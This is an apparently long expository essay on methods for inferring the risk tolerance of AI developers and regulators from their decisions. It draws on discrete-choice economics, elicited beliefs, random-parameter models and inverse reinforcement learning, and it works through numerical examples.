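Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used a method of this kind to measure loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of equal size, in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The method made it practical to measure individuals in such a broad population. Only about half were loss averse, whereas earlier experiments, many of them on students, had suggested 70% to 90%. Politicians and AI executives are at least as unusual a group as students,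 so experimenters would have to test them directly too.

The calculation assumes that errors in the answers are random. A company that wants to look careful will say no to any level of risk that might embarrass it, and the estimate will quickly converge, with high confidence, on the tolerance the company wants to display. Better questions save time with honest respondents but don't correct for dishonest answers.

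### When the measures disagree

If people have a stable attitude to risk, a questionnaire and a gamble should rank them in roughly the same order. Frey, Pedroni, Mata and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* by giving 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. Participants described themselves, took part in games and gambles for real money, and reported how often they did risky things such as smoking.

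The correlations between self-descriptions and paid games were weak. Results from different games did not match well either, so somebody who looked bold in one might look timid in the next. Even a correlation of 0.2 between two measures would mean one accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. An analyst who chose a different game could easily rank the same officials differently.

The self-descriptions did better, with a large common component that Frey and colleagues interpret as a general preference for risk. This component was linked to risky behaviour in everyday life and was stable among 109 participants who returned after six months. The result counts against the view, common among economists, that one should ignore what people say and watch what they do with real money at stake. A few minutes of gambling for small sums may capture how someone approaches that game, while people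 describing themselves can draw on years of experience.

This doesn't mean we can take AI companies at their word, because Frey's participants had no shares to sell and no regulator to reassure. They were also describing themselves, whereas a company's framework is the work of a whole organisation. A paid gamble would reduce the incentive to sound careful, but it might have little to do with how the same person decides whether to release a model. An analyst with both measures for a group of executives should expect them to conflict, and should not assume that the gamble is right. Either measure would be more useful if it were based on the decision itself, with executives told the specific harm and benefit and asked for the probability at which their answer would change from yes to no.

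## Models of choice with error

Suppose a company releases a model that it believes has a 6% chance of causing serious harm. A month later, with the same stakes, it holds back another model that it believes has a 4% chance. Under the release rule, p* must be above 6% to explain the first decision and below 4% to explain the second, so no tolerance fits both. Organisations make inconsistent decisions like these when a committee misreads a test result or runs out of time.

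Soft-optimal choice, also called logit or Boltzmann-rational choice, allows for such mistakes and assumes that they become rarer as the difference between the options grows. An analyst can then estimate p* even from inconsistent decisions.

### From Thurstone to the logit formula

The idea came from psychology. As McFadden (1976) recounts in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an option's value to a person varies at random around an average from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the random part follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

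In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, started instead from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when further options become available. It follows that each option can be given a positive score, so that the probability of choosing it is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all the available options.

The economist Daniel McFadden, who had worked on California's choices of freeway routes in the 1960s, connected the two approaches. He showed that Thurstone's random values produce Luce's formula if the errors are independent and the probability that an error is below y is exp(−e^(−y)). The difference between two such errors follows an S-shaped logistic curve. For a developer choosing between releasing a model and holding it back, this gives

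P(release) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × ΔU)),

where ΔU is the utility of releasing minus the utility of holding back. The parameter β (beta) is the choice precision, which measures how reliably the decision-maker picks the better option. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss, and as β grows the formula approaches the strict release rule.

The "error" in this formula can include more than mistakes. McFadden points out that the same mathematics describes a population of people who each choose consistently but have different tastes. An analyst who pools the decisions of several agencies will therefore find errors even if each agency chose consistently. Anything the analyst leaves out of the model, such as a rival's launch the following week, also counts as error. A low β may mean that the decision-maker was careless or that the analyst knew too little about the decisions.

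Luce's axiom leads to poor predictions when some of the options are nearly the same. In an example McFadden uses, people are equally likely to choose a bicycle or a pony. If a second bicycle of another colour is added, we would still expect half to choose the pony. Luce's formula gives the pony only a third, because it counts the second bicycle as a new option. An analyst of AI releases could make the same mistake by listing "release with filter A" and "release with filter B" as separate options beside "hold back". If the filters hardly differ, the formula will overstate how often the developer releases. The problem does not arise with only two options.

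### Estimating the tolerance from a record of decisions

In the release rule, the utility difference is (1 − p)B − pL, which is the same as B − p(B + L). Putting this into the formula and taking the logarithm of the odds of release gives a straight line in p:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = βB − β(B + L)p.

The line has the intercept βB and the slope −β(B + L). If we divide the intercept by the size of the slope, β cancels:

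βB / [β(B + L)] = B / (B + L) = p*.

A hypothetical developer considered 100 models that it believed each had a 2% chance of causing harm, and released 77. It considered another 100 that it believed each had a 10% chance, and released 12. The log-odds of release are 1.2 in the first group and −2.0 in the second, a fall of 3.2 over eight percentage points, so the slope is −40. Extending the line back to zero risk gives an intercept of 2. The tolerance is therefore 2/40, or 5%, the believed risk at which the developer would release half the time. Real records do not come in such neat groups, so analysts use maximum likelihood, in which a computer finds the intercept and slope that make the observed decisions most probable.

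An analyst cannot estimate β, B and L separately from the decisions. A developer with β = 2, B = 1 and L = 19 has the same intercept and slope as one with β = 0.2, B = 10 and L = 190. The analyst learns only that the loss counts 19 times as much as the benefit. The ratio of the intercept to the size of the slope does not separate the risk attitude from the stakes either, because it still equals the highest acceptable probability if we replace B and L with differences in utility.

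Three developers with the same 5% tolerance may have very different records:

| Intercept and slope | Releases at a belief of 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −4 | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 and −40 | 77% | 50% | 12% |
| 20 and −400 | Over 99.9% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

How often companies release is therefore a bad measure for comparing their tolerances. A developer with an intercept of 1 and a slope of −10 has a tolerance of 10%, twice that of the developers in the table. Yet at a belief of 2% it releases 69% of its models, a smaller share than the developer in the middle row, because its choices are less precise. Analysts should expect developers to differ in precision. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews considerable evidence that the size of the errors varies between people, periods and places.

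With an intercept of 2, the formula has the odd implication that the developer would hold back about one in eight models it believed to be perfectly safe. The formula also treats errors as random, so a systematic bias towards release would raise the estimated risk tolerance.

### How many decisions an estimate needs

Economists use the same kind of ratio to estimate what people would pay for things without a market price, such as preventing an oil spill. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay from discrete choice models* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) shows that the usual way of reporting the ratio's uncertainty is wrong. If the true denominator might be close to zero, the ratio might be enormous, and its standard error is undefined.

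In Carson and Czajkowski's example, the numerator and the denominator are both estimated at 1, and both are just significant at the 5% level. A standard approximation gives the ratio a standard error of 0.51. When they simulated the ratio 100 times, its standard deviation was 0.82. With 100 million simulations it was 12,770, and it would have kept growing with more simulations.

For risk tolerance, a denominator near zero means that the decision-maker hardly responds to risk. Carson and Czajkowski suggest writing the denominator as an exponential, which is never zero or negative. Here that means assuming that a higher probability of harm never makes a release more attractive, which is reasonable. The uncertainty is then finite but may still be very large if the decisions barely vary with the risk.

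They also cite a rule of thumb that the standard approximation is adequate only when the denominator is more than 8.75 times its own standard error. For the developer with an intercept of 2 and a slope of −40, whose beliefs were spread evenly over 2%, 5% and 10%, meeting that condition would take about 340 decisions. An agency that licenses pesticides may have made that many, but a company that releases a handful of major models a year has not.

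### When the analyst has the wrong beliefs

So far p has been the developer's own belief about the risk. Analysts seldom know this belief and often use their own estimate instead, as Starr did with accident statistics.

Suppose the analyst's risk estimates are always ten times the developer's. A model that the developer puts at 2% then appears in the analyst's data at 20%. The intercept is still 2, but the slope is now −4, so the estimated tolerance is 50% instead of 5%. The line fits the decisions as well as before, and observing more decisions would not reveal the mistake. An analyst who thinks AI is much more dangerous than its developers do will therefore conclude that they are reckless, even if they are only optimistic about the risk.

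If the true tolerance is 5% and the analyst's figures are all three percentage points too high, the slope is right but the estimated tolerance is 8%. Random mistakes in the figures also bias the estimate. They flatten the slope, because the developer seems to respond less to risk than it does. If half the variation in the figures is noise, the slope is roughly halved, and the estimated tolerance is about twice as far from the average belief as the true tolerance is. With an average belief of 2%, the estimate would again be about 8%.

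The method cannot estimate the tolerance if the beliefs do not vary. Suppose that the developer put the risk of every model at 2% and released 77% of them. An intercept of 2 and a slope of −40 (a tolerance of 5%) fit this record, but so do 1.4 and −10 (14%) and 5.2 and −200 (2.6%). The analyst can conclude only that the tolerance is above 2%, because the developer released more often than not. A record without refusals also gives no best estimate, even if the beliefs vary, because raising the intercept always improves the fit.

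### Manski's case for measuring beliefs

Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists cannot learn from people's choices alone how they decide under uncertainty. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

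Manski considers six types of proposer. Some want only to maximise their own payoff, while others care equally about both players' payoffs. The types also differ in their beliefs about which offers the responder would accept. The table gives the best offer for each type when the sum is $12.

| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Offer by a selfish proposer | Offer by a fair-minded proposer |
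|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, including two selfish types who fear that the responder would reject a smaller offer. An experimenter who saw only the offers could not tell these selfish types from the fair-minded ones. Similarly, a developer who holds back a model may have a low tolerance for risk or may think the model is very dangerous.

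Economists usually get around this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible, because people trying to learn a probability face the same difficulties as the researchers who study them. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to know. The assumption can also lead to badly wrong conclusions. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they account for it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Experts disagree far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than about the returns to schooling, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

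Manski's solution is to ask people for their probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have done this in surveys about events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. Members of a release committee could likewise write down the probability of each named harm before they vote. Manski also suggests letting people give a range if they are unsure. If the true beliefs in the example could all differ from the stated figures by the same factor, anywhere from half to double, the tolerance of 5% becomes a range from 2.5% to 10%.

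This would be a great improvement on an analyst's guess, but it requires honest answers. A developer that understated every probability by a factor of ten would make its estimated tolerance ten times too low, and so look cautious without changing any decision. Private notes written before a decision are better evidence than figures prepared for publication, although staff who expect a court or regulator to read their notes may distort those too.

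### How the standard model can misorder people

Some analysts want to know the risk attitude itself, perhaps to predict how a regulator would act if the stakes changed. They usually put the utility function with constant relative risk aversion into the logit formula and estimate γ and β from choices between gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this model can imply that a more risk-averse person takes more risks.

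Suppose two people each choose between 10 for certain and a gamble with an equal chance of 5 or 30. One has γ = 2 and the other γ = 3, and both have β = 1. For γ = 2, the utility of an amount x is −1/x, so the sure option is worth −0.1 and the gamble −0.1167. The difference is 0.0167, and the logit formula gives a 50.4% chance of taking the sure option. For γ = 3, the utility is −1/(2x²), the difference is 0.0053, and the chance is 50.1%. The more risk-averse person is therefore slightly less likely to take the sure option, and so looks less cautious.

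Measured in money, however, the person with γ = 3 has the stronger preference. They would give up the gamble for a sure 6.97, while the person with γ = 2 would want 8.57. The misordering occurs because utility has no natural unit. As γ rises, this function shrinks all the utilities here towards zero, so the differences between them become small relative to the errors, which stay the same size.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this happens for every pair of gambles in which people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. Above some level of γ, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble rises with risk aversion. In an example from their earlier working paper, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), people choose between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. The turning point is γ = 0.75, which is a quite ordinary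 level of risk aversion. The same frequency of risky choices may then fit two values of γ, and an analyst who assumes a fixed β cannot assign a very cautious person a value above the turning point.

This problem does not affect the ratio p*, because the analyst estimates the intercept and slope directly, without needing a utility function. The problem remains when an analyst estimates γ from gambles and then converts it into a tolerance.

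### Putting the error in the preference

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the random parameter model, which moves the error from the utilities to the preference. A person's γ varies at random between occasions, and each time the person chooses the best option for their current γ. The probability of taking the sure option is then the probability that γ is above the value at which the two options are equally good.

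In the example, that value is about 1.52. If the error in γ is logistic with precision λ (lambda), the chance of taking the sure 10 is 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(γ − 1.52))). The table compares the two models with β and λ both set to 1.

| Average γ | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Chance of taking the sure 10, with errors in utility | With errors in γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.25 | 44.9% | 37% |
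| 2 | 8.57 | 50.4% | 62% |
| 3 | 6.97 | 50.1% | 81% |
| 4 | 6.29 | 50.03% | 92% |

With errors in γ, more risk-averse people always choose the sure option more often. But the model also implies that nobody ever chooses an option that is worse for every value of γ, and real people sometimes do. Analysts therefore add a small "tremble", a fixed probability that the person picks the wrong option by accident.

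Apesteguia and Ballester compared the models on 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, who had answered lists of questions like Holt and Laury's. The standard model gave an average γ of 0.661 and the random parameter model 0.752, 14% higher. For the most risk-averse fifth of the participants, the figures were 1.465 and 1.869, a difference of 28%.

To show what these differences mean for risk tolerance, the table converts the Danish estimates into the highest probability of failure that a developer would accept. The developer is the one from the earlier example, whose position of 1 would rise to 1.5 after a successful release and fall to 0.1 after a failure.

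| Participants | Errors in utility | Errors in γ |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Most risk-averse fifth, with the precision estimated for all 253 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

The choice of model hardly changes the estimated tolerance of the average participant, but it nearly halves that of the most cautious fifth. In the last row, Apesteguia and Ballester forced this group to have the same precision as everyone else. The standard model then gave the group a γ of only 0.712, which made it look almost as tolerant as the average participant. An analyst comparing several regulators could overlook the most cautious one in the same way by assuming that all were equally precise.

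Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Random utility models with ordered types and domains*, extended the approach so that it no longer requires assuming a particular distribution for the varying preference. Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) developed a version that covers risk and time preferences together. This could matter for AI because the profits from a release arrive soon, while a catastrophe might come years later. A developer who seems to tolerate a lot of risk may instead give little weight to the distant future.

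### The dispute since 2018

In *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Anna Conte and John Hey defended the standard model. They pointed out that a lower estimate of γ is not necessarily biased, since nobody knows the true value for the Danish participants. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from each model and fitted both models to every set. When the choices came from the standard model with a γ of 0.661, the standard model recovered that value and the random parameter model gave 0.696. When they came from the random parameter model with an average γ of 0.752, that model recovered the average and the standard model gave 0.676. Each model therefore recovers the true value if people make the kind of errors it assumes.

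It matters that their simulations estimated β together with γ. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated γ separately for each of the Danish participants. The standard model squeezed the estimates into a narrow range when they imposed one error size on everyone, but most of the estimates agreed with those from other models when they let the error size differ between people. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, similarly found that a single error size can distort the estimates if some tasks involve utilities on a much larger scale than others, and that allowing a few different sizes makes the estimates stable again.

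Keffert and Schweizer also think that critics of the standard model demanded too much. If two gambles have the same worst outcome but one has slightly more uncertain prizes at the top, an extremely risk-averse person looks almost only at the worst outcome and hardly cares which gamble they get. It is then reasonable for them to choose the safer gamble less reliably than a moderately risk-averse person would. Similarly, an AI developer might have to choose between two release plans that carry the same chance of the same catastrophe and differ only in how uncertain the profits are. Its decision would be poor evidence of how it regards the catastrophe.

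Keffert and Schweizer propose measuring the strength of a preference in money and adding the errors to that amount. In a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, the probability of taking the sure amount then rises with risk aversion again, as expected. In the example with a sure 10, it becomes 81% for γ = 2 and 95% for γ = 3, if β is 1 per unit of money.

*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) proves that the standard functions can still misorder people when each person has their own errors. Suppose Anne has a γ of 0.8, and Bob is less risk-averse, with a γ of 0.3, but has larger errors. Offered a sure $10 or an equal chance of $4 and $16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When all the amounts are tripled, the model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob, which reverses their order. Some choice produces such a reversal for any two values of γ, even if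 the errors also vary from choice to choice, provided that similar choices have errors of similar size.

The shape of the utility functions causes this. Sung and Wincelberg compare the second derivatives of two people's functions, which measure how sharply the functions bend. For γ = 2 and γ = 3, the ratio of the second derivatives is 2x/3, which grows without limit as the amount x increases. At large enough stakes, the less risk-averse person always has the larger utility difference. Sung and Wincelberg recommend functions for which this ratio stays bounded. One option is to build everyone's utility from the same two functions, say with γ = 0.5 and γ = 3, and give the second more weight for more cautious people. Large differences in the errors can still put people in the wrong order, but the utility functions no longer guarantee it.

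Sung and Wincelberg's result does not contradict Conte and Hey, who asked whether analysts can recover γ from choices like those they observed. Sung and Wincelberg were also concerned with predictions about larger stakes. An analyst who tests AI executives with gambles over a few hundred dollars to learn how they would treat a risk to millions of people needs such a prediction. With the usual utility functions, the analyst could predict that the executives who looked most cautious in the experiment would be the boldest with the larger risk.

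## Inverse reinforcement learning for sequences of decisions

Developers usually make several decisions about the same model. They test it, restrict what it will do, offer it to a small group of users, open it to everyone and occasionally withdraw it. Each step changes what they know and what they can do next. The methods in the previous section treat every decision as a separate yes or no, so an analyst who uses them has to count a month of further testing as either a yes or a no.

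Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for sequences of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a reward for each outcome and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. An analyst using IRL starts from the behaviour and a model of the situation, and works out which rewards would explain that behaviour.

### What a delay reveals

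Suppose a developer gains 1 from a safe release and loses 19 if the model causes a certain harm, so its risk tolerance p* is 5%. It can also run one more test, at a cost of 0.1 in staff time and delayed sales. The test catches a dangerous model 75% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If the developer believes that the probability of harm is p, its options are worth:

- 1 − 20p for releasing now
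- 0.8 − 5.65p for testing, then releasing only if the model passes
- 0 for cancelling

Releasing now is best if p is below 1.4%, testing is best between 1.4% and 14.2%, and cancelling is best above that. An analyst would therefore put the tolerance at 1.4% if they counted each delay as a refusal, or at 14.2% if they counted continued work on the model as acceptance. The true tolerance is 5%, but the observed decision doesn't change at that value because testing is best on both sides of it.

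At a believed risk of 4%, this developer would release if it had to decide today, but it tests first because the result might change its mind. Releasing now is worth 0.2 and testing is worth 0.57, so the information is worth the delay. If the delay reduced the payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.1, perhaps because a rival was about to launch, the developer would release at once. It would then look more risk-tolerant even though its tolerance was the same.

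A limited release to vetted users also works as a test. It brings some of the benefits and risks of a full release, and it shows the developer how people use the model. A developer who releases in stages may have a low risk tolerance, or may find this an efficient way to learn.

### A small decision process

To apply IRL, the analyst first models the situation as a Markov decision process. Its standard components are a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting point, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The next state depends only on the present state and the action.

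For a developer that starts with a believed risk of 4%, the process has three states in which it must choose:

| State | Believed probability of harm | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 4% | Release, test or cancel |
| Passed | 1.1% | Release or cancel |
| Failed | 23.8% | Release or cancel |

Testing leads to "passed" with probability 87.4% and "failed" with probability 12.6%. Releasing or cancelling ends the process, which is short enough to ignore discounting. The analyst is assumed to know all of this, as well as the benefit of 1 and the test's cost of 0.1, but not the loss L.

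### Bayesian IRL

A Bayesian analyst lists candidate values of L and gives each a prior probability. For each candidate, the analyst works backwards from the end of the process to find what every action is worth, assuming that the developer will choose well later. The soft-optimal formula then converts each action's worth into the probability that the developer takes it. The table shows the results for three candidates, with a choice precision β of 4.

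| Tolerance | Loss L | Value of releasing now | Value of testing | Chance that the developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 2% | 49 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 75% |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the actions observed, multiplies the result by the prior, and rescales so that the candidates sum to 100%. With equal priors, this gives:

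| Tolerance | One-shot model that counts a delay as a refusal | IRL, if the developer tests | If it tests, passes and releases | If it releases untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 27% | 28% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| 2% | 71% | 36% | 33% | 1% |

In the one-shot model, the delay is strong evidence of a low tolerance, but in the sequential model it is barely evidence, because testing is the best action for all three candidates. Even the complete sequence of testing, passing and releasing hardly moves the probabilities from their starting values of one-third each. An untested release is much more informative.

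If the model failed the test and the developer released it anyway, the calculation would put nearly all the probability on the 10% tolerance. But even a developer with that tolerance would do this only 0.4% of the time. The analyst should then suspect that the true tolerance is higher than any on the list, or that the developer did not believe the test.

Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to list. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) credits Ramachandran and Amir with introducing Bayesian IRL in 2007, using a computer to draw random samples from the probable reward functions.

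### Maximum-entropy IRL

In the most widely used form of IRL, the analyst describes each course of action by a few features, such as the number of tests and the amount of risk accepted, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) describes how a computer then finds the weights. The computer starts with a guess, calculates how much of each feature a soft-optimal decision-maker with those weights would produce, and compares this with the record. If the predicted total for a feature is too high, it lowers that feature's weight, and it repeats this until the predicted and recorded totals agree.

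In the release example, let the feature be the believed probability of harm at release, counted as zero for cancelled projects. The model predicts that the developer accepts an average risk per project of 2.2% if L = 9, 1.4% if L = 19, and 0.7% if L = 49. If the developer's actual average is 1.4%, the estimated loss will be about 19, which implies a tolerance of about 5%.

Many patterns of behaviour have the same average, so the method assumes the most random (maximum-entropy) one to avoid adding anything that the average doesn't show. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that fitting rewards this way tends to give high rewards to actions that people take often, even if they are not the best actions. For example, a developer that always tests for two weeks out of habit will appear to value two-week tests.

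### When many goals fit the same behaviour

Amin and colleagues show that watching someone perform a single task cannot identify their reward function, because infinitely many others would produce the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore keep every reward function under which the observed behaviour comes within a stated amount of the best possible. When they observe another decision-maker with the same goals, they keep only the reward functions that fit both, which may narrow the set.

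Suppose the developer in the example always tests when it believes the risk is 4%, then releases the model if it passes and cancels if it fails. In another project with the same stakes, it believed the risk was 2% and released without further testing. The table gives the risk tolerances consistent with these decisions.

| Assumption about the developer | Tested project alone | Both projects |
|---|---|---|
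| It always chooses the best option | 1.3% to 13.3% | 7.0% to 13.3% |
| It never falls more than 0.05 short of the best | 1.2% to 17.0% | 5.7% to 17.0% |

The narrower ranges in the upper row depend on assuming perfect choice. A developer with a tolerance of 6% would lose only 0.04 by skipping the test in the 2% project. If it made that mistake, an analyst who assumed perfect choice would rule out its true tolerance. Kim and colleagues' guarantees likewise hold only if the stated shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

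When that holds, their method can recover the right set of rewards from sufficiently varied behaviour, even if nobody in the data behaves almost optimally. They also constructed data sets for which their method's worst error is as small as one likes, while the maximum-entropy estimate stays wrong by at least a fixed amount. An analyst who fits a maximum-entropy model could therefore keep getting the wrong answer even as the data improve.

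Amin and colleagues found a way for an observer who can choose the tasks to identify the rewards almost completely. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty to one option and sees whether the person switches. Each task halves the range of possible rewards, so about ten tasks narrow it by a factor of a thousand. To apply this to a developer, the observer would offer it a series of different payments to release or withhold the same model. A regulator that sets fines can do this to a limited extent, but outside researchers can't.

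### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

So far we have assumed that the developer judges its options by their average value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most work on IRL makes this assumption. If the developer is actually risk-averse, the analyst will mistake its caution for a response to higher stakes and overestimate the loss.

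*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) replaces the average with a coherent risk measure. Such a measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions. A plan that never costs more than another cannot count as riskier. Adding a certain cost of 5 raises the number by 5. Doubling every cost doubles the number. The risk of two plans together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying does not add risk.

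The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of causing no loss, an 8% chance of a loss of 10 and a 2% chance of a loss of 100.

| Share of cases considered (α) | CVaR |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2.8 |
| Worst 10% | 28 |
| Worst 5% | 46 |
| Worst 2% | 100 |

The worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% that cost 100 and the next 3%, which cost 10, so their average cost is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10)/5 = 46. A developer that could avoid all these costs by paying 5 for certain would decline if it cared about the average over all cases, and pay if it looked only at the worst 10%. It would switch from paying to declining at α = 56%, so declining shows that α is above 56%, provided the analyst knows the costs and probabilities.

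Every coherent risk measure is also equivalent to an average taken with distorted probabilities. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope, and uses the one that gives the plan the highest average loss. For CVaR at 10%, the envelope contains every distribution that raises no outcome's true probability more than tenfold. The worst of these gives an 80% chance of losing 10 and a 20% chance of losing 100, so the average loss is again 28.

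In the release rule, a developer who looks at the worst share α of cases acts as if the harm were 1/α times as likely. As long as p is below α, its tolerance is

p* = αB / (B + L).

With B = 1, L = 19 and α = 20%, the tolerance is 1% instead of 5%. A developer who considers only the average outcome has the same tolerance if they put the loss at 99. They also make the same decisions if they put the loss at 19 but believe harm is five times as likely as the analyst thinks. An envelope can therefore describe a person's beliefs, attitude to risk or a mixture of the two. This is a drawback for measuring risk tolerance, though Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage because a robot driving near people only has to predict what they will do.

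### The driving game

Singh and colleagues infer the envelope by starting with all possible probability distributions and using each observed action to rule some out. In simulations with three possible outcomes and known costs, about 20 observations were enough to come close to the true envelope.

Sequences of decisions are harder to learn from because an observer sees only the reaction to what actually happened. A driver may have planned to brake if the car ahead slowed down, but an observer won't see that plan if the car speeds up. Similarly, when a model passes its tests, outsiders don't learn what the developer would have done if it had failed. Singh and colleagues therefore used a soft-optimal model for sequences and estimated the envelope and the costs together by maximum likelihood.

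Singh and colleagues tested this on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly carried on, accelerated or braked (30% probability each) or changed lanes (10%). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to about a minute of each person's driving, used it to predict a further 51 segments, and compared its errors with those of a risk-neutral model.

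On average, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error by about 11% for both the distance between the cars and their relative speed, but the gains varied widely. For one very cautious participant, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the errors fell by 22% for distance and 23% for speed. For another, who stayed about three lengths behind and seemed to be risk-neutral, the error in distance fell by only 2.6% and the error in speed rose slightly.

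In the cautious driver's envelope, the probability of braking ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%. The risk-sensitive model did best when the cars were close and a collision was possible. At one such moment, it predicted with about 89% probability that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further. The risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. Cost weights alone could not explain the difference, since they were nearly the same in both models for this driver.

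The experiment is good evidence that a risk-neutral model mispredicts cautious people, though ten drivers are too few to say how common such people are. It can't show why the driver was cautious, because nobody asked the participants how likely they thought the car was to brake. The envelope may reflect a mistaken belief about that probability rather than an aversion to risk.

### Losses, past gains and impatience

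People also judge outcomes against a reference point, such as what they already have. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, include this by valuing an outcome y relative to a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses.

The ratio of k₋ to k₊ measures loss aversion, and the zeta exponents set the attitude to risk separately for gains and losses. A computer adjusts these parameters until the soft-optimal choices they imply match the observed ones.

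Ratliff and Mazumdar tried the method on simulated travellers who could take a taxi ride now or wait for a lower price, using real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. The more loss-averse travellers waited less, because their satisfaction with the trip fell as time passed and so waiting was a loss. A developer that sees its rivals' progress as a loss might likewise release early because it is loss-averse, and an observer could easily mistake the early release for boldness.

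They also used a simulated grid of squares with rewards and penalties to test the effect of assuming the wrong kind of value function. They generated 10,000 paths from an agent that treated gains and losses differently. When they fitted a function of the right kind, the predicted action probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.015 on average. When they fitted a function that could not bend in opposite directions for gains and losses, the average difference was 0.054. Both fitted functions still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so an analyst who checked only that path would not have noticed the difference.

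The reference point may also move. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would gamble if they had just earned €1,000 but take the €50 if they had earned nothing. Standard IRL assumes only the present state matters, so it treats such a person as inconsistent. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task, and 10 made choices that depended on their earlier winnings. A company with a very profitable product may likewise accept a risk it would have refused a year earlier.

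Lazzati and Metelli estimate the attitude to risk separately from the goals. Even if the analyst knows the goals, behaviour in one situation leaves a set of possible attitudes, and two of these can lead to entirely different actions when the probabilities or rewards change. Behaviour in several situations narrows the set. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of inferring goals and attitude together for later work. The newer method by Wu and colleagues doesn't solve it either. It estimates the random variation in rewards as well as their average, but the analyst has to choose the risk measure in advance, which was CVaR at 5% in the main experiments.

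### The balloon task

Liu and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to a standard psychological test of risk taking. Participants pump up a balloon on a screen and earn 10 points for each pump. They can stop and keep the points at any time, but if the balloon bursts they lose everything they earned on it. The bursting point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 128. If the balloon has survived so far, the expected gain from pump i is

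(1290 − 20i) / (129 − i).

The expected gain from another pump is 10 points for the first pump and about 7 for the thirtieth. It becomes negative after the sixty-fourth, so someone who wants the highest average score should stop there. The 23 students in the experiment averaged only 29 pumps. Bursts lower this average by ending some attempts early, but participants cashed in about 74% of their balloons before they burst.

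The students' choices may not reflect the risk aversion that Liu and colleagues see in them, because nobody had told the students the odds of a balloon bursting. A student who thought that most balloons burst by the sixtieth pump would be right to stop at about thirty, even without any aversion to risk.

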